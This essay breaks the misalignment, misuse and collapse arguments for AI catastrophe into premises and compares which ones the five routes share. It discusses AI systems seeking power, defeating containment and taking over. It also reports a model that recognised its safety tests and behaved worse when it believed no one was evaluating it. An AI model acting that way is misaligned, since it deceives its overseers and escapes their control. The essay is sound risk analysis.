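# Premises shared by the misalignment, misuse and collapse arguments for AI catastrophe

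## The three arguments written out as premises

People argue on three grounds that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. The misalignment argument is that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and will take power from humans or destroy humanity. The misuse argument is that people will use obedient AI to cause mass destruction or to seize lasting power. The collapse argument is that AI will break the systems societies depend on, or gradually remove human influence from them, without anyone intending a catastrophe. Misuse and collapse each have two versions that work quite differently, so there are five routes to catastrophe: AI takeover, destruction by a small group, seizure of power, abrupt collapse and gradual disempowerment.

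The objection that a chatbot has no desires, and so will never turn on anyone, may be right. It bears directly on AI takeover but not on misuse, because a terrorist could still use an assistant that has no desires of its own. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, because they find a rogue machine implausible. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power such AI would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create.

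We need to know what each argument assumes to see what an objection removes from it, but the people who make these arguments rarely state all their assumptions. Whether those assumptions are true is a separate question.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of this literature uses "catastrophe" in a strict sense. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not be a catastrophe in this sense.

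There is more than one way to lose everything for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent endpoints:

- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible collapse: humans may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation (which need not resemble the present one).
- Permanent disempowerment: humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic means of getting it back. People might be numerous, healthy and rich all the while.

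Each endpoint requires a different explanation. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the people who survive the initial disaster, since human populations are scattered across the globe and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors could never reorganise. Showing that they had failed to do so by some date would not be enough. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain what would stop people from taking back the decisions they had delegated to AI, since people often delegate decisions and later take them back.

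Sienicki and Sienicki also split the probability of reaching an endpoint into two parts. With "disaster" for what they call a civilisation-scale catastrophe, their sum is:

P(endpoint) = P(disaster) × P(endpoint given the disaster) + P(endpoint without a disaster)

The last term, which is easy to forget, covers the case in which humanity loses control of its future without any sudden disaster. Leaving it out of the sum requires an argument that it is zero.

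### What a premise does

A premise is one of the claims from which a conclusion follows. For example, the argument that tonight's cooking could burn down a house might have four premises: someone has left a pan of oil on a lit stove; nobody is watching it; the oil will catch fire and the flames will reach the cupboards; and nobody will put them out in time. Each premise is required, because this argument doesn't reach its conclusion without it.

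A further premise might be that a strong wind is blowing. Wind would spread the flames and make losing the house more likely, but houses burn down on still nights too. This is an aggravating premise, one that makes the outcome likelier or worse but that the argument doesn't need. Removing a premise and checking whether the rest still support the conclusion shows which kind it is.

Which premises an argument needs depends on its conclusion. An argument that one house will burn may not need a premise about wind, but an argument that the whole street will burn might well need one. A false premise defeats only the arguments that rely on it. Turning off the stove prevents a fire from a pan of oil but not one from bad wiring in the attic, whereas a working sprinkler helps in both cases. Similarly, some objections to AI catastrophe address only one argument, while others address a premise that several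 arguments share. The person raising an objection often does not say, or know, which kind it is.

### AI takeover

Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the most explicit early version of the misalignment argument. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070.

Carlsmith's first premise is that it becomes possible and affordable to build what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what they would achieve by gaining power over humans. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. The third is that it is much harder to build APS systems that would not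 seek power in unintended ways on any input they receive than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact, which he sets at more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this scales up until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Sixth, that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

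Carlsmith keeps the last step separate, though it may look redundant, because he does not assume that humans should hold on to power in every circumstance. He has in mind disempowerment that runaway systems impose on people.

The argument depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system that wants to prove theorems can use money and computers, and it can't prove anything once someone has switched it off. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup as a strategic agent would.

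Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, so that the probabilities can be multiplied into a total. Readers of his draft objected to this method. In the forum discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he conceded that his conclusion could come true even if some of his premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of his second premise. He still defended splitting the argument into premises, because it can be hard to see from a single claim how many things have to go wrong together.

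Carlsmith thinks a fast or concentrated "take-off" (a steep climb in AI capability, perhaps with one project far ahead) would make the risk worse, but unlike some people, he does not treat it as essential to the argument. The premise of vastly superior intelligence can also be replaced. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, list three ways AI systems might come to hold great power. They could be far more capable than people at the tasks that matter. They could be merely capable but cooperate in extremely large numbers, since software is easy to copy. Or people could voluntarily hand power over to them, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

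Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument, identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. The reviewer says they also assume, with little defense, that nobody can build superintelligence in the near term without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

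*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents the same case as four claims that must all hold. The first is that current techniques can reach superintelligence. The second is that systems developed this way do not share the aim of human survival, and that indifference to it is enough to make them lethal. The third is that a misaligned superintelligence defeats containment and oversight. The fourth is that the first lethal failure is final, because the misalignment stays hidden until humans have lost control and humanity cannot recover from extinction.

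Unlike Carlsmith's argument, the book's version depends on superintelligence and on there being no usable warning. Carlsmith sets a lower bar for capability and treats warning shots and corrective feedback as real possibilities that would have to fall short. Showing that trouble will come with plenty of notice would therefore answer Yudkowsky and Soares, but would only make Carlsmith's fifth premise less likely. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's framing also leaves out every catastrophe involving weaker AI that comes about through human malice or decaying institutions. They add that the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an international treaty against building superintelligence, needs further arguments to show that a treaty is the best means and that governments must sign it now.

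Taking the weaker claim wherever the two versions differ gives these premises for AI takeover:

1. Developers become able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that represent what power over humans would do for those plans.
2. Companies and governments have strong reasons to deploy such systems, and they do.
3. Some of the deployed systems have goals their makers did not intend, and seek power over humans in pursuit of them.
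4. Humans fail to contain or correct these systems before the systems, taken together, hold more power than humanity.
5. Humanity never regains control.

### Destruction by a small group

The misuse argument assumes that AI does what its user wants. In the more familiar version, a few people use AI to make a weapon they could not have made before.

1. AI systems become able to supply the knowledge, planning or labour that a small group lacks for making a weapon of mass death.
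2. A group willing to cause mass death gets the use of such a system, and the system obeys.
3. The group also succeeds at the physical work: it obtains materials, makes the weapon and releases it.
4. Defences fail to stop the weapon or to limit the harm.
5. Humanity dies out, or the survivors never rebuild.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term dangers because much of the work behind them involves software and information, the capabilities are getting easier to acquire, and they can do great damage. One of his scenarios combines several kinds of AI. Persuasion tools make it easy to recruit technically skilled people for mass-casualty attacks, while drones, cyberweapons and AI-designed pathogens become widely available to the groups recruiting them.

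An accident could take the place of the willing group in the second premise, too. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes language models advising groups that could not otherwise develop a biological weapon, and notes that pathogens leak even from highly secure facilities. If AI multiplies the number of places that hold such pathogens, a leak could cause a catastrophe that no one intended. The objection that very few people want to kill everyone therefore weakens this argument but does not fully defeat it.

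War between states fits only part of the list above. Martin ranks it as the biggest threat he examines, because AI speeds up weapons development, makes the future look like a winner-takes-all contest, and may lead automated command systems to misread an enemy. None of this requires weapons to become cheap enough for a small group, because the states that would fight already have laboratories and armies. The argument from war does share the final premises on the list, that people fail to limit the harm and fail to recover from it.

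### Seizure of power

In the other version of the misuse argument, people use obedient AI to rule.

1. AI systems become able to do the work for which rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. One leader, company or faction controls such systems, the systems obey, and no rival can match them.
3. That actor uses them to take power to which it has no right.
4. Courts, armed forces, the public and competitors fail to stop it.
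5. The new rule comes to cover most or all of humanity.
6. Nobody can ever remove or reform it.

People who make this argument tend to leave the fifth premise unstated. A coup in one country is a calamity for that country, but it permanently disempowers humanity only if the ruler also wins abroad or several such rulers divide the world among them. Martin states this premise explicitly. His category of totalitarianism covers cases in which AI helps one value system gain absolute control over most or all of humanity, and he sketches several ways this could happen. Military and economic advantages from AI might favour dictatorships over democracies enough for them to conquer the world. Surveillance and persuasion might also spread a totalitarian ideology across borders without a war.

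In Martin's most awkward scenario, governments build up surveillance for a good reason, to catch small groups making weapons with AI, but the powers outgrow that purpose and become permanent. A defence against one kind of misuse then supplies the means for another, which is partly why Martin concludes that no single strategy covers the risks of misuse.

### Abrupt collapse

In the collapse argument, catastrophe results from dependence on AI, even if nobody wants it and no AI system pursues a goal of its own.

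1. Societies come to rely on AI systems for services they cannot live without, and these systems depend on one another or share the same weaknesses.
2. A shock, whether an accident or an attack, makes some of them fail.
3. The failures spread from system to system until essential services break down across much of the world.
4. People cannot isolate the failures, do the work without AI, or restore the services in time to prevent a collapse.
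5. The survivors never regain the capacity to rebuild.

Martin's "Cascading Collapse" scenario illustrates this. Hackers backed by a rogue state launch an adaptive virus at an enemy's financial system. It spreads through a worldwide network of AI services into commerce, health care and defence because so many of those services run on language models with the same vulnerabilities. It also exploits a flaw in a chip's design. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild or replace the damaged systems and rethink their design. The case belongs with collapse rather than misuse because, although the hackers meant serious harm, the result went far beyond what they intended.

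Accidents could start the same chain. Bales observes that AI might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still leave the world worse off, if its mistakes bring down an entire interconnected system while human mistakes would have damaged only one part.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events, typically a superintelligence escaping human control, kill humanity or permanently cripple it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions add up over years and make economies, political institutions and social trust less resilient, until a modest trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

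She traces the process in stages that systems analysts use for power grids and financial markets. A small disturbance spreads through links between systems, as when one bad trade sets off a chain of automated trades, and feedback amplifies it. Past a critical threshold, the whole network changes state at once, like glass shattering under increasing pressure. Her example describes a world in 2040 with three problems, none of which would end a civilisation on its own: AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals control networks of hijacked household devices strong enough to attack a national power grid.

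In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, damage builds up gradually and then collapse comes fast. Abrupt collapse could in principle also happen without that buildup, if a hidden flaw in one widely used model brought down healthy institutions. Accumulated damage is therefore a required premise of her hypothesis, but only an aggravating factor in the collapse argument as a whole.

Bales's own argument resembles Kasirzadeh's. It makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms; these harms will interact, doing much more damage than the sum of their separate effects; and the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, disinformation is bad by itself, and worse in a country where automation has just put many people out of work.

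Bales's version is especially useful because it grants three assumptions that optimists often offer as reasons for calm. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make ever more paperclips. He also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools, although some harm comes from their failure to adapt. He argues that even then the danger is plausible enough to deserve study, including the danger of extreme concentration of power or of humanity's slow disempowerment.

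### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the last route, in which AI improves step by step, without an intelligence explosion. Every system may do roughly what its owner asked, yet humans still end up with no say over their future.

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at nearly all the work that economies, states and cultures run on.
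2. Competition pushes firms, governments and individuals to replace people with AI.
3. Economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people, and they serve people less as the need disappears.
4. The loss of influence in one of these systems speeds the loss in the others.
5. People do not organise to halt the process while they still can.
6. Humanity cannot win its influence back.

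The argument depends most on its third premise. People keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes by acting on them directly, through voting, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a second influence matters more, which is that institutions cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to sustain the people who provide them. They think this influence gets less notice because no one has ever seen it absent.

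A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas have worked, mostly for their own benefit, to bring it to her. They do so because she has money, which she earns by working. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way money flows through the economy. People then have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

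States have similarly depended on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens, so the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military and has less reason to answer to everyone else. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil revenue. Automated police and armies would remove another check on governments, since human soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls.

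Ideas have spread through human minds, so an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm culture could do. Once AI systems produce, pass on and select ideas among themselves, an ideology could thrive even if its human followers fared badly.

People would let this happen because each step benefits whoever takes it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in its command structure fears falling behind a rival that has removed them. Firms also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the replacement happen sooner. The three systems also don't reliably correct one another's failures. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that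 no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but nearly all economic activity and most decisions have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could end in extinction.

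Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires a sudden jump in capability or a plot among machines. The first premise is still demanding, because it requires AI to become able to replace people at nearly everything, even if progress is slow.

The fifth premise is that societies will not resist effectively, and it comes from a critic's objection. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios societies slide towards ruin without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked movements, counter-movements and political conflict that changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the slide and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the pressures spill from one system into the next, with companies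 using their new wealth to shape both policy and public opinion. That explains why resistance might fail but does not show that it would, so the absence of effective resistance is a separate assumption.

### Two faults in writing the arguments out

Two mistakes in putting an argument into numbered steps are especially harmful when the purpose is to find out what an objection removes.

An argument written out as premises can hide its conclusion inside one of them. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares, accuses them of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If a superintelligence is defined as something that outplans all of humanity in pursuit of its own long-term goals, and those goals are not ours, then "humanity would lose" follows almost from the meaning of the words. The real disagreement is then over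 whether anybody could or would build such a thing. The reviewer at The Argument also locates the dispute there, and thinks most intelligent critics picture a much better ChatGPT rather than a malevolent machine that people outwit.

A claim hidden in a definition should be stated as a separate premise and argued for, so that readers can dispute it. MIRI does this in its own statement of the case, where it argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.

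A single adjective can have the same fault. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in "unrecoverable collapse", and Martin's totalitarian regime imposes its values "without any possibility of resistance or change". Both phrases describe outcomes worth fearing, but they also include the claim that the harm would last forever, which is a separate premise and perhaps the hardest to support. "AI will help terrorists make an extinction-level virus" assumes even more, because a virus is extinction-level only if vaccines, quarantine and distance all fail to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not support the whole pathway, and combining several claims in one premise can lead readers to think it does.

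The other mistake is to merge two versions of an argument that depend on different things. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this in its entry on "gradual or accumulative loss of control". The entry uses Kasirzadeh's definition, in which lesser disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The accompanying diagram follows Kulveit and colleagues instead. It shows AI displacing workers, who eventually can't afford what they need to survive, and this requires no triggering event. A reader who became convinced that societies recover well from shocks might reject the whole entry, even though that finding wouldn't affect the argument about displaced workers.

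Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini avoid the error in a related case. They separate the claim that AI systems would seek power from the singularity hypothesis, the idea that human-level AI would set off rapid further progress towards AI far beyond that level. The hypothesis, if true, gives one reason to expect systems strong enough to be dangerous, but such systems might still arrive more slowly if it is false.

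Merging premises does the most harm in the misuse argument, where "bad people will get hold of powerful AI" combines two different premises. Destruction by a small group requires dangerous AI to be available to people with few resources, while seizing power requires it to be unavailable to nearly everyone except the person seizing power. A law that confined the strongest models to a few trusted companies would make destruction by a small group harder but seizing power easier.

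## Checking which premises are really shared

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, draws five worries from a single assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and because AI runs faster than human brains, they take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He casts the reader as the national security adviser of a major state, who must work out what could go wrong.

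Amodei would worry about five things:

1. Autonomy: the country may have hostile goals of its own and be strong enough to dominate the world.
2. Destruction: the country may follow orders, like a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists may hire some of it.
3. Seizing power: a dictator or a company may own the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: the country may be peaceful but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
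5. Indirect effects: the country's inventions may change the world so quickly that societies become unstable.

Each of the five worries relies on a different part of the assumption that such a country will appear, so some of them still apply even if it never does.

Of Amodei's worries, destruction depends least on his assumption of a country of geniuses. He is most afraid of biological weapons, and he thought the models of early 2026 were probably already approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree but no biology degree through the whole process of making one. That requires a good technical assistant, which is much less than a country of geniuses. However, he puts the possible deaths in the millions or more, and humanity could recover from an attack that killed millions. His worst case is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules,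 which nothing on Earth might be able to digest and which could crowd out all other life. He thinks only AI far more capable than any model of the time could speed up its creation. An attack that ends humanity may therefore depend on much of his assumption, even though a serious attack doesn't.

The worry about seizing power depends on who else has an AI "country of geniuses". Amodei compares a state that has one, fighting states that have none, to humans at war with mice. Much less capable AI might be enough if nobody else had anything comparable. If every great power had a country of geniuses, none could easily conquer the others, but he points out that each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

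The argument that AI will disrupt the economy still holds if AI arrives slowly, but not if its abilities are narrow. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Machines took over most of that work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei doubts that displaced workers will find new jobs this way again, because AI increasingly matches the whole range of human cognitive abilities and so will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Speed makes the transition more painful, but he says it does not by itself prevent employment from recovering. If AI were good at only a few trades, we could expect displaced workers to move to other jobs, as farm workers did.

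The worry about autonomy mostly fails without the assumption. Amodei thinks a hostile AI country would have a good chance of taking over because it would combine skill in hacking, research, persuasion and statecraft. People could probably contain a hostile system that lacked those skills, unless they had already handed it power. The worry about indirect effects is mainly about a century of progress happening in a decade, so it is also much weaker if progress is slow. But one of his examples, people letting an AI tell them what to do and say all day, could happen at any pace of progress.

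### Four candidates and three checks

Amodei's list doesn't line up exactly with the five routes. He has no separate entry for abrupt collapse, and he discusses the central idea of gradual disempowerment, that citizens lose their leverage once the economy can run without them, under economic disruption. But the same method works for the routes. Four assumptions come up so often in arguments about AI catastrophe that they look like common ground:

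- Capability jump: what AI can do rises past the level that the route needs.
- Response lag: laws, institutions and safety practice trail behind what AI can do.
- Concentrated or permanent harm: one actor or group of AI systems gains far more power than anyone else, or the damage lasts forever.
- Weak defences: the means of preventing or limiting the harm are not good enough.

The third candidate contains two claims that need separate treatment, because power can be concentrated temporarily and damage can be permanent without anyone gaining power.

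A premise is shared, in the sense that matters here, if more than one argument uses it and the same evidence would support or refute it in each. Three checks help to establish this:

1. Delete the premise. Does the argument still reach its conclusion?
2. Ask how strong the premise has to be. Does each route need the same amount of it?
3. Ask which way it pushes. Does it help one route while hindering another?

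Sienicki and Sienicki advise anyone comparing two risk assessments to compare the pathways before the final probabilities, which is close to the first check.

### Deleting each premise

None of the five routes needs the "capability jump" to be sudden. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly do without a sudden jump. So does *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), in which institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. However, that paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work, already exists. The gradual scenarios still need AI to become highly capable, even if it takes longer, and Jedlička observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

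Sudden effects are not evidence that AI improved suddenly either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ people, machines or both, with AI improving smoothly. Under one set of conditions, firms gradually reduce their human share. Under another, firms staffed by people continue until AI production becomes cheaper, and then the industry replaces them. Unemployment could therefore rise slowly for years and then spike, even if AI never improves abruptly.

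If AI never reaches the necessary level of capability, four of the routes fail. Abrupt collapse could still happen, because it depends on how much people rely on AI, and people can rely on mediocre technology.

Response lag makes every route more likely, but none of them requires it. Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised some of its pre-release safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A system like that might pass a well-designed test even if regulators had introduced it in time. A small group might likewise get past up-to-date rules, and a government that seizes power can write the laws itself, so it doesn't need them to be out of date. All five routes do require the response to fail, whether or not it comes late, and this is the premise of weak defences.

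Only the argument about seizure of power fails without concentration. As the last section explained, Carlsmith does not treat a concentrated take-off as essential to AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment can happen among thousands of competing firms. Abrupt collapse is more complicated because it can happen in different ways. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish services that fail together because they share a weakness from services that fail because another service has failed. Reliance on a few AI models makes shared weaknesses more likely, but failures can also spread between connected systems that have nothing else in common.

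None of the arguments can establish an existential catastrophe without permanence, because an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. But Nielsen uses "xrisk" (existential risk) as shorthand for a range of outcomes that includes disasters killing "only" hundreds of millions of people. If those disasters count, destruction by a small group or abrupt collapse doesn't have to be permanent to qualify, though permanence would make it worse. So two people may disagree about whether permanence is a required premise because they are defending different conclusions.

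### How much of each premise a route needs

An AI could help a small group cause destruction while being highly capable in only one dangerous field. One that helps someone make a pathogen need not be good at law or strategy. But the help has to be practical. Amodei is less concerned about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an ordinary person through weeks or months of work and fixes mistakes along the way. How capable the AI must be in that field also depends on the outcome. Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of people. He says nobody yet knows of one. Finding one could take much more ability than copying a known disease.

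To seize power, a group has to be ahead, but whom it has to be ahead of depends on its aim. A ruler who wants to conquer the world has to be ahead of rival states, while one who wants to stay in power at home has to be ahead only of the population. Amodei imagines a world divided into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the blocs are evenly matched and the people inside them are helpless. That would still disempower nearly everyone. Evidence that the leading countries are evenly matched therefore counts against a single world ruler, but much less against several rulers who divide the world among them.

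Gradual disempowerment can proceed slowly, and it doesn't require any system that can outthink humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that "gradual" only means gradual compared with the standard scenarios, so the process might still feel fast to the people living through it. It requires AI to take over a wider range of human roles than any other route does. Kulveit and colleagues include even art and companionship. This breadth matters because, according to the forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the need for human labour holds the process back, even in culture. If AI replaced only half of human work, that need would still slow the process to some extent.

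Economists have a further reason to think that even if gradual disempowerment doesn't require superintelligence, AI that is only slightly better than people may not be enough. Under the law of comparative advantage, people can still earn a living by trading with someone better at everything, as long as they are less outmatched at some tasks than at others. Amodei replies that this starts to fail if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even tiny costs of dealing with people could outweigh the gains from trade. He adds that wages might be very low in any case.

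AI takeover requires a narrower range of capabilities, but the ones it depends on must be stronger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a demanding version, in which AGI surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. But AIs could also take over without superintelligence, through great numbers or delegated power, so rejecting superintelligence answers only the demanding version and leaves the others just as likely.

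### Premises that push in opposite directions

Obedience isn't one of the four candidates, but people often propose it as a solution to the whole problem, and it shows why the third check is necessary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI obedient would reduce the risk of takeover and increase the risk of misuse. A dictator would need an AI that follows instructions. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle, since some methods could make AI safer without making it more useful to tyrants, but that many current methods plausibly do increase the risk of misuse.

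Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made early chatbots much more polite. Nielsen thinks this helped to make ChatGPT a success and to start a race towards superintelligence. If so, a safety technique sped up the development of capabilities that several other routes to catastrophe depend on.

Some of the four candidates also describe conditions that increase one risk but reduce another. Restricting access to AI hinders terrorists but helps a would-be dictator (discussed in the last section). Amodei shares Martin's fear that defences against terrorists could lead to a surveillance state. He also sees a tension between taking time to build AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead of dictatorships.

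Even capability can raise the risk of one catastrophe while lowering the risk of another. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes organisations that replace workers with AI whose output is still uneven. They save money immediately but lose the people who could check and repair the work, and by hiring fewer juniors they stop producing the next generation of experts. This is most dangerous while AI is good enough to replace the staff but not to manage without them. Better AI could make abrupt collapse less likely by failing less often. It would also give people less reason to keep human workers, which makes gradual disempowerment more likely.

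### The result

The table marks each premise as required, aggravating or not needed for each route, with a reason in the contested cells.

| Route | Capability jump | Response lag | Concentrated power | Permanent harm | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Required, though great numbers or delegated power can replace superintelligence | Aggravating: a deceptive system might pass up-to-date tests | Aggravating: many separate systems could take over together | Required | Required: containment and correction fail |
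| Destruction by a small group | Required, but in one field only | Aggravating: an attack might get past up-to-date rules | Not needed: wide access to AI makes this route easier | Required for an existential catastrophe, aggravating for mass death | Required: the weapon gets through and spreads |
| Seizure of power | Required: AI must replace the people whom rulers depend on | Aggravating: the government may be the one seizing power | Required, but over the population rather than every rival state | Required | Required: courts, armies and the public fail to stop it |
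| Abrupt collapse | Not needed: heavy reliance on mediocre AI is enough | Aggravating: late rules let dependence build up | Aggravating: failures can also spread between unlike systems | Required for an existential catastrophe, aggravating for a severe disaster | Required: backups and repairs fail |
| Gradual disempowerment | Required across nearly all human work, at any speed | Aggravating: institutions that adapt quickly may drop people sooner | Aggravating: competition among many firms could have the same effect | Required | Required: political resistance fails |

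The columns for permanent harm and weak defences are marked "required" for every route, at least for an existential catastrophe. This agreement comes partly from what "catastrophe" means. Any argument for a lasting catastrophe, such as an asteroid ending civilisation, has to assume that nobody prevents or reverses it. So the agreement doesn't yet show that one piece of evidence could settle the matter for all five routes.

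### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest in their paper of October 2026 that several pathways raise a common question, which is whether people's control over AI can keep up with what AI can do. They call the difference the capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the ability of AI systems, at time t, to do things with serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, G rises, even without any sudden jump.

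The idea is attractive because it combines capability, response lag and weak defences in one expression. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn against taking it too literally, because neither quantity has an agreed measure. Scoring each from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and a single total could hide a fatal weakness in one safeguard if others improved. They recommend keeping separate requirements for different kinds of failure.

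Even with perfect measurements, a growing gap would not necessarily mean danger. Suppose that capability and control were measured on a common scale and that people were safe exactly when control exceeded capability. If capability rose from 10 to 14 while control rose from 20 to 21, G would grow from −10 to −7, but people would still be safe. If capability rose from 20 to 21 while control rose from 15 to 16, G would stay at 5, but people would be in danger throughout. Slow institutions don't always widen the gap, because existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, or a company may delay releasing it until safeguards are ready.

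The gap G also doesn't measure whether a disaster is permanent, because Sienicki and Sienicki define control as prevention and account for survival and recovery separately. G could be large in a world that recovers well from disasters, so it can't be all that the arguments share.

They also write a separate risk function for each of four pathways: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. They avoid a single equation because multiplying capability, autonomy, access and so on would give a risk of zero whenever any factor was zero. An AI assistant with no autonomy would then appear harmless even if it was helping a terrorist. The function for misalignment includes autonomy, persistence and strategic skill, while the one for misuse leaves these out and includes the severity of the harmful use. They don't specify the form of any function or give any numbers.

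Nielsen instead proposes that the common core is the destructive power AI makes available, whoever wields it. This fits AI takeover and destruction by a small group well, but it is not common to all five routes, because gradual disempowerment doesn't require it. Even if no recipe for ruin existed, people could still lose their jobs, their bargaining power and eventually their say in government.

### The same words in different premises

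Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in all four of Sienicki and Sienicki's functions, but this does not prove that the arguments share three premises. The letter C, for capability, can stand for skill in virology in one function and skill in strategy in another. The most common error in comparing the arguments is treating a premise as shared because the same word appears in each.

"It will happen too fast for us to respond", for example, could appear in an argument for any of the five routes, but it would mean something different in each. In AI takeover, it may mean that AI systems act faster than the people overseeing them. In destruction by a small group, it may mean that a disease spreads before anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. In seizure of power, the new ruler may secure control before opponents can organise. In abrupt collapse, failures spread before engineers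 can isolate them. In gradual disempowerment, companies replace workers over years or decades while legislators fall behind. Faster vaccine production would help with the disease but not the workers. Passing laws in weeks might help the workers but would be far too slow for failures that spread in minutes.

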